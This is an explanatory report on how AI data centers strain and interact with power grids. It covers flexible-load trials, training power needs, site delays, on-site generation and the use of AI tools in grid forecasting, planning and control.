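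Batteries and generators let a data center draw less power from the grid without slowing its computers. Batteries respond in a fraction of a second, but the ones in most large data centers last only minutes. Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and PJM's emergency procedure gives sites 15 minutes to switch to them. At the most constrained of the six PJM sites, Brancucci and colleagues' cheapest plan used roughly 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 to 60 MW of gas generators, and relied on the data center to cut its computing by up to 25%. The batteries would hold about 600 MWh, but the longest transmission shortage at that site required 2,299 MWh.

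Backup equipment that runs for a few dozen hours a year is expensive per unit of energy, and it comes from the same backlogged suppliers that utilities use. Johnson and colleagues point out that a data center with its own full backup may only have moved the power plant from the utility's side of the meter to its own.

### Trials with real chips

EPRI started the DCFlex program in October 2024 to test flexible data centers. It has ten demonstration sites, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*. The first results came from Phoenix, where Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and a local utility on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips. At 400 watts each, the chips could draw about 100 kW.

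On May 1 and May 3, 2025, Emerald AI's software cut the cluster's power by 25% and held it there for three hours while local electricity demand peaked. It lowered and restored power over 15 minutes, as the utilities had asked. Each job was labeled with the most slowdown its user would accept (none, 10%, 25% or 50%). Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

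The test conditions were favorable. Before the tests, the team had measured how each job responded to power limits. Depending on the mix of jobs, 18 to 28 of the 32 servers ran work that could slow by at least 25%.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder trial, which ran for five days in London in December 2025 on a 130 kW cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips. The control software received no advance notice of when jobs would start or finish. EPRI and National Grid, a British grid company, sent 22 requests based on past events, some without warning. One was based on the surge in demand when football viewers switch on their kettles.

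The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% within about a minute in others. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed because the software delayed other jobs. EPRI's *DCFlex* accurately reports that the trial didn't disrupt critical workloads, but it doesn't mention the delayed jobs.

Williams and colleagues also moved work from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. They limited the power of a 60 kW cluster in Ashburn for three hours, and a matching cluster near Chicago took over some of its requests. Power use in Chicago rose by only 3.1 kW. The researchers describe the traffic as live, but a benchmarking tool generated it. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin.

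Google has gone further with utilities but has published less detail. Norris and colleagues list earlier cuts to Google's non-urgent computing in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that specifically cover machine learning work. Google had already reduced such work during three events for a utility in Omaha. These agreements are better evidence than a trial of a company's willingness to take part, but without metered results, outsiders can't tell how much power the utilities gained.

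No results from a full-size AI data center appear to have been published by early December 2026. In 2025, Emerald AI and Nvidia announced plans for a flexible 96 MW site in Manassas, Virginia, which would be more than 700 times as large as the London cluster.

Cryptocurrency mines have made large cuts in their electricity demand. One company in Texas reduced its load by as much as 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining. Mines are a weak comparison for AI data centers because miners have no customers waiting for answers, and electricity is a much larger share of their costs.

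Utilities also need to know what a "flexible" data center has agreed to do. In March 2026 EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary classification that more than 70 utilities, technology companies and other organizations helped develop (EPRI Journal, 2026). It covers how much notice a site needs before reducing demand, how long it can sustain the reduction and how many times a year it can make one. Three months later, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centers were still looking for common operating guidelines.

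### The cost of idle chips

AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so their owners don't want to switch them off. Suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000 and lasts five years. It draws 1.68 kW including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

Hardware: $40,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $0.91 an hour

Electricity: 1.68 kW × $0.08 ≈ $0.13 an hour

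Idling the chip wastes about $540 worth of hardware for each megawatt-hour saved, nearly seven times the price of the electricity. If the owner could have rented the chip out for $3 an hour, the loss is about $1,800 per megawatt-hour, so no owner would idle it just to save on electricity.

Avoiding a capacity charge can be worth much more. At PJM's latest auction price, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. A data center that avoided this charge by idling a megawatt of chips would save money if it idled them for less than about 220 hours a year, counting the cost of the hardware, or 66 hours, counting lost rental income. Both limits are well above the 22 full-power hours in the Duke study's 76 GW case. At the far lower 2024/2025 price, the limit based on hardware cost would have been about 19 hours, which helps explain why few data centers took part in such programs before.

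Jesse Jenkins, a co-author of Brancucci's study, argued in Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* that an earlier connection is worth even more. A site that opens one year sooner gains 8,760 hours of computing. If it lost 22 hours a year to cuts, it would take about 400 years to lose that many.

This answer is convincing for a company still waiting to connect, but less so for the grid operator, because the company gains nothing more from its promise once it is connected. If the operator asks it to reduce demand on a hot afternoon several years later, the company will compare the cost of doing so with the penalty for refusing, unless the operator can disconnect the site itself, as Texas law now allows.

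### Service, pollution and cuts that last for days

Many customers, such as a hospital using AI to read scans or a company running a chatbot, can't wait for answers. Berkeley Lab estimates that inference, the computing that produces these answers, already uses most of AI servers' power, while training made up 50% to 90% of the workloads in the Phoenix test. In data centers that rent space to many tenants, the building's owner also doesn't control the tenants' computers and may owe them money if service suffers.

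Supporters reply that much inference can wait, such as an overnight job that summarizes documents. Companies can also offer lower prices to customers who accept delays. These are good reasons to expect moderate cuts from many sites. When a region needs data centers to cut nearly all of their load, however, urgent requests have to move elsewhere or run on backup power.

Data centers' backup power usually comes from diesel engines. If engines that just met the federal emissions limit for emergency engines supplied all the energy cut in the Duke study's 76 GW case, they could emit about 10,500 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel a year. That is well under 1% of national nitrogen oxide emissions, but a few data center clusters would produce much of it. Batteries and cleaner engines would reduce this pollution but cost more.

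Flexibility can also increase pollution from ordinary power plants. In Khanal and colleagues' model of PJM, carbon dioxide emissions in 2038 rose by 33% because old coal plants ran more in place of new gas plants that were not built. A carbon limit would change this result. Ross and Ewing found that flexibility tends to favor renewables over new gas plants, so the effect on emissions depends heavily on which plants a region already has and what it would otherwise build.

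Long cuts are the hardest for data centers to make. The longest trial in London lasted ten hours, and Brancucci and colleagues expect some cuts in PJM to last about 16 hours. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the longest cut in any region grows from 8 hours with 50 GW of new load to almost five days with 125 GW. Four-hour batteries can't cover a cut of almost five days, and customers won't wait that long for most work. The practical answer is to limit how much flexible load connects in each region, or to require generators with enough fuel for several days. Even the 8-hour figure may be too low for a severe winter, because the model used only 2024 weather.

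### From one cluster to a gigawatt site

A 1 GW data center draws about 7,700 times as much power as the London cluster. The basic methods should still work, since each chip responds to a power cap in the same way, but the jobs may be very different. In the trials, the software managed many small jobs and could protect the important ones. A gigawatt site might run a single training job on most of its chips. To reduce demand, the operator would then have to slow or stop the whole job, because chips that work in step must wait for the slowest.

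The trials also measured power at the chips and racks, but a grid operator needs a cut at the site's connection to the grid. If cooling and electrical losses add 14.5% to a site's computing load and don't fall when the computers slow down, a 25% cut in computing power is only a 22% cut at that connection. Cooling should eventually fall too, but a test on one cluster inside a larger building can't show how quickly.

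Fast cuts in demand can endanger the grid when several large data centers make them at once. Ten sites of 1 GW that each cut 30% in 40 seconds would remove 3,000 MW of demand, about as much as the first wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026. The grid could handle a planned reduction more easily than a sudden one, but operators would still have to stagger their requests, as they do with backup generators.

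Planners need to know how often a data center would fail to respond. The London cluster met all 22 requests, but a system that fails 10% of the time would still have about a one-in-ten chance of doing the same. Emerald AI employees wrote most of both trial papers, and the company sells the software, so tests by independent groups would be more convincing. If many sites use the same software, one bad update could make them all fail at once. A grid operator that relied on 10 GW of cuts would then have far less protection than it expected from testing each site separately.

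## Evidence on whether electricity limits the growth of AI

Electricity limits AI if companies would run more computing with more power and nothing else changed. Chips that sit in storage because no building has power for them are evidence of such a limit. If companies run out of chips or money first, more power would make little difference. A data center company has good reason to accept cuts to its power supply in exchange for an early connection only if it is short of power.

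### From computation to power

A training run requires a certain number of arithmetic operations, so its power use depends on how quickly the company wants to finish. Suppose a run needs 10^28 operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and draws 1.7 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment:

10^28 ÷ 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10^21 operations a second

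1.16 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 1.16 million chips

1.16 million × 1.7 kW ≈ 2 GW

That is about 100 times the computation in recent runs for leading models. The 1.7 kW figure comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. The figure is for Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 0.7 kW by itself. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which works out to 27 MW at 1.7 kW each.

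The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, so the 2 GW run would need only about 0.5 GW (2 ÷ 1.4^4) with chips from four years later. Doubling the length of the run to 200 days would also halve the power it needs. But AI companies dislike very long runs, because a competitor that starts later with better methods may finish with a better model.

Splitting a 2 GW training run across four sites doesn't change the total demand, but each local grid has to supply only 0.5 GW. The sites need fast fiber links to exchange results. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a design for a 10 GW run at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, though Epoch expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

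Inference can use a lot of power in total, but it rarely needs all of it in one place because each request is small, which makes the work easier to spread out. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that a text query uses 0.1 to 0.6 watt-hours and an agent's task uses several to tens of watt-hours. If a billion people each sent ten text queries a day at 0.6 watt-hours per query, they would use an average of 0.25 GW. If each also gave an agent one 30 watt-hour task a day, that would add 1.25 GW.

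### The power needs of the largest runs and sites

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* that the largest training runs in 2030 would each draw 4 to 16 GW. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Computation for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. With chips improving by 40% a year and runs getting about 15% longer, power would grow by a factor of:

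4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 a year

Epoch and EPRI forecast the power demand of the largest training runs using growth factors of 2.2 to 2.9, where the lower figure is the historical rate. The largest runs in 2025 drew more than 100 MW. Epoch and EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power they forecast, so their range describes what companies would want if the trends continued.

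No known site is that large yet. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center at the end of November 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power, which is the capacity of the computing hardware without cooling. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the site. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. The 99 sites on the list had 15.7 GW of IT power in total, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead.

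Epoch infers these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images or, when it knows the number of chips, multiplies that number by the power per chip. About 80% of its estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 1,000 MW could therefore easily have 750 or 1,350 MW. A large site may also run many jobs at once, so its capacity is only an upper limit on the power used by any one training run there.

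Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The second yearly rate is about 1.4 times the first, which matches the yearly improvement in chips.

In 2024, Epoch concluded that power would probably limit AI training before chips, data or communication delays between chips did. It expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the first ones passed 1 GW in 2026. Its central estimate for all AI data centers in the United States was about 30 GW in 2030. Epoch later estimated that AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and it assumes that roughly half of global AI capacity is in the United States.

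The 2024 study was too cautious about power mainly because it assumed total data center capacity would grow by about 15% a year, in line with utilities' plans. But the comparison is rough, because Epoch's estimates of current capacity have changed a lot. In August 2025, Epoch estimated US capacity at 5 GW, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of 30 GW worldwide a few months later.

### Which sites were late in 2026

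In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast the month in which each of five sites would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. It called Microsoft's Fayetteville site a borderline case. Epoch has since published dated construction records for the other four in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Prometheus*.

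The records list IT power, which is lower than total power. To estimate the total, Epoch usually multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for Amazon sites and 1.4 for most others. Amazon's New Carlisle site therefore reaches 1 GW of total power at about 830 MW of IT power, and the others reach it at about 710 MW.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Date implied by the records | Delay | Signs of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
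| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | Some backup generators incomplete in February |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 | Up to 4 months | Cooling, batteries and turbines arrived in stages |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months | Substation looked complete in July, but work continued inside four buildings |
| Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | January to April 2027 | 8 to 11 months | Finished halls waited for gas plants |

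Meta's Prometheus campus is the clearest case of a lack of power delaying computing. On August 31, infrared drone video showed four of six tent-like halls running, while the gas plant beside them operated at about 69% of capacity. Another twelve halls farther north looked finished but had no power. Epoch expected six of these and the two idle halls farther south to start by the end of November, when two gas plants were due to be fully running. The other six depend on a third plant due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the halls looked complete. The images can't show whether Meta has chips ready for the idle halls.

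Part of the apparent delay at Prometheus comes from a correction. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed six buildings that it had wrongly counted as part of the AI site, according to its *Changelog*.

The dates for the other sites are also approximate. Epoch often assumes that a building starts running about five months after its roof is finished, and a satellite image can't show whether the computers inside are on. In April, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, implied that only 200 MW was running there, so Epoch pushed back its estimated dates for the later buildings. The November date for the last two buildings is an estimate based on the pace of construction.

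Long delays can have causes other than electricity. The first building at Microsoft's site in Wisconsin started in April 2026, about a month later than forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts completion of the whole campus in May 2028, eight months later than Epoch had expected, after Microsoft replaced part of the design with nine new buildings.

Large sites already under construction are also a favorable sample, because Epoch adds a planned site only once construction has begun and the site has a good chance of completion. Projects that never found power are therefore missing. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* claims that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames a shortage of power equipment. It is an opinion piece that also describes AEP Ohio as having paused all new connections, though regulators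 ordered the utility to end that moratorium in 2025. The 12 GW claim is therefore weak evidence of how much capacity is late, and even weaker evidence of the cause.

### Reasons to think power is the main limit

Some companies have had chips they couldn't power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Thomas quotes him in *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 survey by the data company Cleanview, and describes a similar problem at Crusoe, which develops the Abilene site. Crusoe had bought all the turbines it could get and still had racks of chips without power.

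These accounts are the most direct evidence that power is scarce, because the companies had already paid for the chips. But Nadella complained about a lack of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to receive computers. A building can be unready because it lacks a grid connection or because contractors haven't finished the cooling.

A company that wants the most efficient kind of power plant cannot build one quickly. Three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) control about 80% of the market for the largest gas turbines, and some customers must wait until the early 2030s for delivery. Utilities need the same turbines for new plants, so the shortage also slows the growth of grid supply for data centers. According to NYU DRI, the wait for transformers was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now four or five years.

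Grid connections in northern Virginia can take as long as seven years, according to Thomas. An article in Works in Progress calls the availability of electricity the main bottleneck, but attributes the bottleneck to the backlog of connection studies, not to a shortage of energy.

AI companies also expect to need a large amount of electricity compared with past growth. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and called supplying it a significant challenge. Anthropic would benefit from faster permits and grid connections, so its estimate is partly an argument for them.

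### Reasons to think companies can get around it

AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than other customers. Epoch estimated in 2025 that a typical large AI site cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Crusoe ordered 1.21 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic for $1.25 billion. Even with installation, batteries and gas pipes added, the power plant is a small part of the site's total cost.

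Electricity also costs little to buy compared with the revenue from computing. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1 MW of continuous power costs about $0.7 million a year. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. If on-site generation doubled the price of electricity, the extra $0.7 million would be 6% of that revenue. At the Nebius rate, a 1 GW site that opened a month late would lose almost $1 billion in revenue, nearly as much as Crusoe's turbines cost.

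*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for Epoch, concludes from such figures that companies willing to pay for chips can probably also pay for power. Its example is a 140 MW site that xAI brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. Four of Ostrovsky's colleagues at Epoch had argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Both views differ from Epoch's 2024 conclusion that power would be the first constraint on AI's growth.

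The cost argument shows that companies will pay almost any price for power, but not that suppliers can deliver it. A buyer who outbids everyone else for a turbine gets it sooner, but the number of turbines stays the same until factories expand. The argument is persuasive mainly because companies have found equipment that utilities rarely buy. They are installing truck-mounted generators, ship-type engines, rebuilt jet engines, and fuel cells that make electricity from gas without burning it. Only one of the 59 projects in Thomas's survey includes plans for the largest turbines on site.

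If companies can get power this way, chips or money may become the limit. The IEA expects memory for AI chips to stay scarce through 2027. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Chips therefore seem more likely than money to run short first.

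The IEA's November 2026 outlook names delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). It also finds that planned projects in Texas, northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026), published earlier in the year, found that data centers' electricity use rose quickly even as the bottlenecks tightened. Different limits can apply to different companies at the same time. In 2025, for example, Microsoft could have spare chips while a smaller company with a powered building couldn't buy any.

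### How well on-site generation works

Companies have planned much more on-site power than they have built. Thomas counted about 90 GW of planned generation at 59 US data centers, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity.

| Stage in mid-2026 | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

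The two Colossus sites accounted for about three-quarters of the operating capacity. Thomas expects a total of about 3 GW by the end of 2026. His estimates for the end of 2027 range from 5 GW, if many projects run late, to 13 GW, if every project with a signed tenant opens on time.

Problems with permits or fuel supply can delay on-site plants, just as queues delay grid connections. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI and Oracle's sites, and Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for the gas plant that most of its deliveries to Microsoft depend on. Supplies of alternative equipment are limited too. The 2.45 GW plant would use fuel cells from Bloom Energy. In mid-2026, Bloom could make only about 1 GW of fuel cells a year, and it aimed to double that by the end of the year.

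A site without a grid connection needs its own reserves because it can't draw power from the grid when a generator fails. Cleanview reports that each of Meta's Ohio plants has 30 generating units that can produce up to 258 MW for a rated output of 200 MW, so a plant could lose more than a fifth of its generation and still meet its rating. Each plant also has about 86 MW of batteries, which can follow the rapid power swings of AI training better than engines can.

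Generators have a short record as the main power source for large AI data centers. The oldest of the large projects, Colossus 1, started in 2024, and no operator appears to have published outage figures. Thomas notes that no one has run Caterpillar's piston engines at the scale of the largest planned sites, which would need thousands of them. These plants are better suited at first to training than to inference, because training can resume after an outage. Several companies therefore plan to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup.

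In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed turbines there, according to an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* that Ostrovsky cites. Ostrovsky also reports that the turbines may have lacked pollution controls. The timing suggests that the turbines were responsible, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other sources. Fuel cells avoid most of this problem because they emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines.

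Small turbines also burn more gas per unit of electricity than the large, efficient plants that companies can't get. A simple turbine emits roughly 0.5 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.35 for an efficient new plant. The difference is about 1.3 million metric tons a year for 1 GW of continuous power. Data centers as a whole now get about 65% of their electricity from nonrenewable sources, up from about 60% in 2020, according to Ostrovsky. The share for the US grid is about 57%.

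### The comparison with China

China has much less trouble supplying power. The technology analyst Rui Ma toured Chinese AI centers in 2025 and wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large generation and storage. The post warns against comparing the two figures directly.

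Wind and solar farms produce well below their rated capacity on average. If China's new farms average a sixth of their rated capacity, they supply about 72 GW, close to the 74 GW average load that Berkeley Lab forecasts for all US data centers in 2030. Most of the new farms' power will go to other customers, but China could supply many more data centers.

Even so, China has less AI computing. Its data centers used about 140 TWh in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 TWh in the United States, according to *The Weakest Link*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's large AI site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China makes fewer advanced chips, and US export controls have restricted its purchases of foreign ones.

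Abundant power is therefore not enough to lead in AI computing. The comparison is less informative about the United States, where companies can buy the best chips but more often struggle to power them. It suggests that China could catch up quickly in computing if it solved its chip problem, while US companies would still be waiting for turbines and power lines.

### How long a delay the evidence supports

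Construction records indicate that New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene were each delayed by about two to four months relative to the forecasts. Only the longer delay at Prometheus is clearly linked to power. Electricity may have caused none of the delay at the other three sites, and at most it set them back by about four months.

However, the forecasts already allowed for waits the companies knew about, so the total effect could be larger. Construction times give a rough upper bound. Colossus 2 took about 16 months from the start of land clearing to reach 1 GW, compared with about 25 for New Carlisle and 29 for Abilene. If the whole difference came from waiting for power, getting power sooner would have saved the two slower sites about 9 to 13 months. The actual saving would almost certainly have been smaller, because Colossus 2 started with an existing building and its owner accepted unusual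 costs and local opposition to finish quickly.

The most plausible reading of these records is a delay of a few months for the largest AI companies by late 2026. The effect on the country's total AI computing may be larger, because smaller developers have less money to spend on alternatives to waiting for a grid connection, but no one has measured it well.

The computing capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so a four-month delay means the largest site has about a third less computing at any given date. AI progress would slow by less than that, because companies can use several sites and improve their methods while they wait. There is no solid evidence so far that a lack of power has delayed a leading model by a year or more.

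Longer delays could come later. If the record for site power keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, a site of about 2,260 MW should be running by August 2027. The largest site in Epoch's records, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will not reach that size until May 2028, nine months later. Nearly all of that delay comes from the revised completion date, which Epoch links to the redesign and not to a lack of power. Other companies could still build a larger site before then, or split their training across several sites.

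## Tests and uses of AI in running power grids

Grid operators and utilities also use AI, partly to manage the demand and connection requests that data centers create. They use it to forecast demand, check applications to connect, and advise control room staff. Researchers have tested programs that run a simulated grid without human help. Mistakes become more dangerous as software gets more control. Staff can correct a poor forecast during the day, but a wrong command to a circuit breaker takes effect at once.

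Most AI systems in daily use on power grids are machine-learning models that each use patterns in past data to do one narrow task. Language models, the technology behind chatbots and agents, are newer to the power industry.

### Forecasting demand and weather

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that the Texas grid operator already runs. One predicts how much energy batteries will have stored, and the other predicts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. ERCOT averages the predictions of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's error, and adds a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather.

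In 2019 Britain's grid operator, then part of National Grid, reported that a model built with the Alan Turing Institute had improved its day-ahead solar forecasts by a third. The operator has since used forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a nonprofit whose software tracks clouds in satellite images. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to many national weather services, put an AI model into regular use in February 2025. It reported that the model outperformed its physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures.

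A better forecast lets an operator keep fewer plants on standby. If the typical error in a solar forecast falls from 600 MW to 400 MW, an operator that holds twice the typical error in reserve can release 400 MW. But a model that is more accurate on average can still be less accurate on the coldest morning in ten years, when the forecast matters most.

### Checking applications and studying connections

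PJM uses a tool called HyperQ, from Google's sister project Tapestry, to help review applications from new power plants. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 811 projects applied and 715 qualified for study, with a combined capacity of more than 200 GW. PJM is still evaluating what difference the tool makes.

The figures for HyperQ's speed come only from the vendor's side. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article sponsored by Google, claims that HyperQ checks applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a task that normally takes weeks. The claim is plausible, since much of the work is confirming that a developer controls its land or signed the right form. However, the engineering studies that follow this first step take one to two years.

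The evidence is stronger for speeding up the interconnection studies themselves. FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to grid operators in 2025 that software from Pearl Street Technologies had taken 10 days to redo a study that took MISO, the Midwest operator, nearly two years to do manually. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) quotes him as saying that the two versions had "largely similar results". A small difference can still matter to a developer if it means having to pay for an expensive line or transformer. The software is mainly an automated physics solver, so the best-documented speedup owes little to machine learning.

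Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. ERCOT has also proposed a model to predict which power plants in its queue will be built. Such predictions could be more valuable than faster studies. PJM has 51 GW of generation with signed agreements, but faster studies can't help the many projects in that group that have stalled over permits or supplies or have no construction under way.

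### Optimal power flow

Many of the more ambitious proposals depend on a calculation called optimal power flow, which finds how much each power plant should produce to keep the total cost as low as possible. Total output must equal demand plus losses, each plant must stay within its range, and no line can carry more than its limit.

Suppose two power plants and a city are at the corners of a triangle, joined by three identical lines. Plant A produces power for $20 per megawatt-hour and plant B for $50. The city needs 900 MW. Electricity spreads over every available path, so two-thirds of each plant's output reaches the city over its direct line, and a third goes around through the other plant's corner. Ignoring losses, the direct line from A to the city carries:

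flow = (2/3 × output of A) + (1/3 × output of B)

If this line can carry only 500 MW, plant A can produce at most 600 MW, and the expensive plant has to supply the rest.

| Solution | Plant A | Plant B | Flow from A to the city | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 900 MW | 0 MW | 600 MW | $18,000 |
| Cheapest within the limit | 600 MW | 300 MW | 500 MW | $27,000 |
| Slightly wrong answer | 630 MW | 270 MW | 510 MW | $26,100 |

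A real grid is far harder to solve. ERCOT has about 1,250 generating units and sets their output every five minutes. The full equations also include voltage, which makes them nonlinear. Operators must also make sure the grid would survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant. For a grid with 10,000 lines, that means 10,000 extra cases, and checking every pair of lines would add about 50 million. ERCOT says this version of the calculation is so slow that it has to limit what it studies in real time.

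Neural networks can quickly estimate how much each power plant should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Researchers solve the problem with a conventional solver for thousands of combinations of demand, then train a network on the results. The solver improves its answer step by step, while the trained network produces one in a single pass. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) added steps that enforce the power balance and correct violations of limits. On a small test grid, its method came within about 0.2% of the lowest cost and ran about ten times as fast as a standard solver. *CANOS* (Piloto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that its network came within 1% of the lowest cost in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds, and that it gave promising results on grids with up to 10,000 connection points.

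Scoring answers by cost alone is misleading. In the triangle, the slightly wrong answer costs $900 an hour less than the best legal one because it breaks the limit, so a benchmark that compared only costs would rank it first.

A line can usually carry a 2% overload for a while as it heats up and sags, but many limits exist to leave room for the next failure. If another line trips during the overload, the extra flow may trip the overloaded line too, and the failures can spread. Errors also add up with frequent use. A program that sets output every five minutes runs 288 times a day, so a 1% error rate means almost three bad answers daily.

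Engineers can get much of a neural network's speed without trusting its answers. Checking a proposed answer against the grid's equations is far quicker than finding the best one, so a conventional program can check each proposal and, if it is unsafe, either reject it or use it as a starting point for its own search.

### Advice for control rooms

Programs that advise operators are further from routine use. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has worked on a tool that suggests ways to reroute power through substations to relieve crowded lines the next day, and staff choose among them. The U.S. Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

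ERCOT thinks language models could collect readings from across the grid during an emergency and recommend steps such as cutting load. But it cautions that the models have little training in power engineering, and that their answers vary by chance and don't necessarily obey the laws of physics. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* goes further, saying that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for the systems that control physical equipment. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote this guidance with the FBI and agencies in several allied countries.

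Tests published in 2026 are starting to show where language-model agents go wrong. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a grid model, a set of tools and a limited number of checks. The agent has to find the equipment failures that would do the most damage, propose remedies the rules allow, verify them and submit a report. A hidden program then recalculates whether the remedies would work. Agents differed in whether they found the worst failures, wasted checks on duplicates, supported their reports with evidence, and submitted an answer at all.

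The hidden recalculation is the most useful part of the design, because a well-written report can still describe a remedy that overloads another line. But the benchmark covers only steady conditions, so a good score would be little evidence of how an AI handles the fractions of a second in which data centers disconnect. Researchers also released *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) and *PowerBench* (2026) within about three months of this benchmark. By November, others had proposed an agent for connection studies in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026).

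An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterward what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Investigators would need records of this after a blackout.

### Programs that act on their own

Automated systems already act on the grid without human approval. Relays disconnect lines, and control systems adjust power plants' output every few seconds. These systems follow fixed rules that engineers can inspect. Machine-learning software has direct control mainly at the edges of the grid, for example in programs such as Tesla's Autobidder that schedule when a battery charges and sells power. No transmission operator is known to let a neural network switch its lines unsupervised.

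The best public evidence on that level of authority comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions led by the French transmission operator RTE. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can switch lines on or off, change how they connect inside a substation, and adjust the output of power plants. The run ends if overloaded lines trip and the grid can no longer serve its customers.

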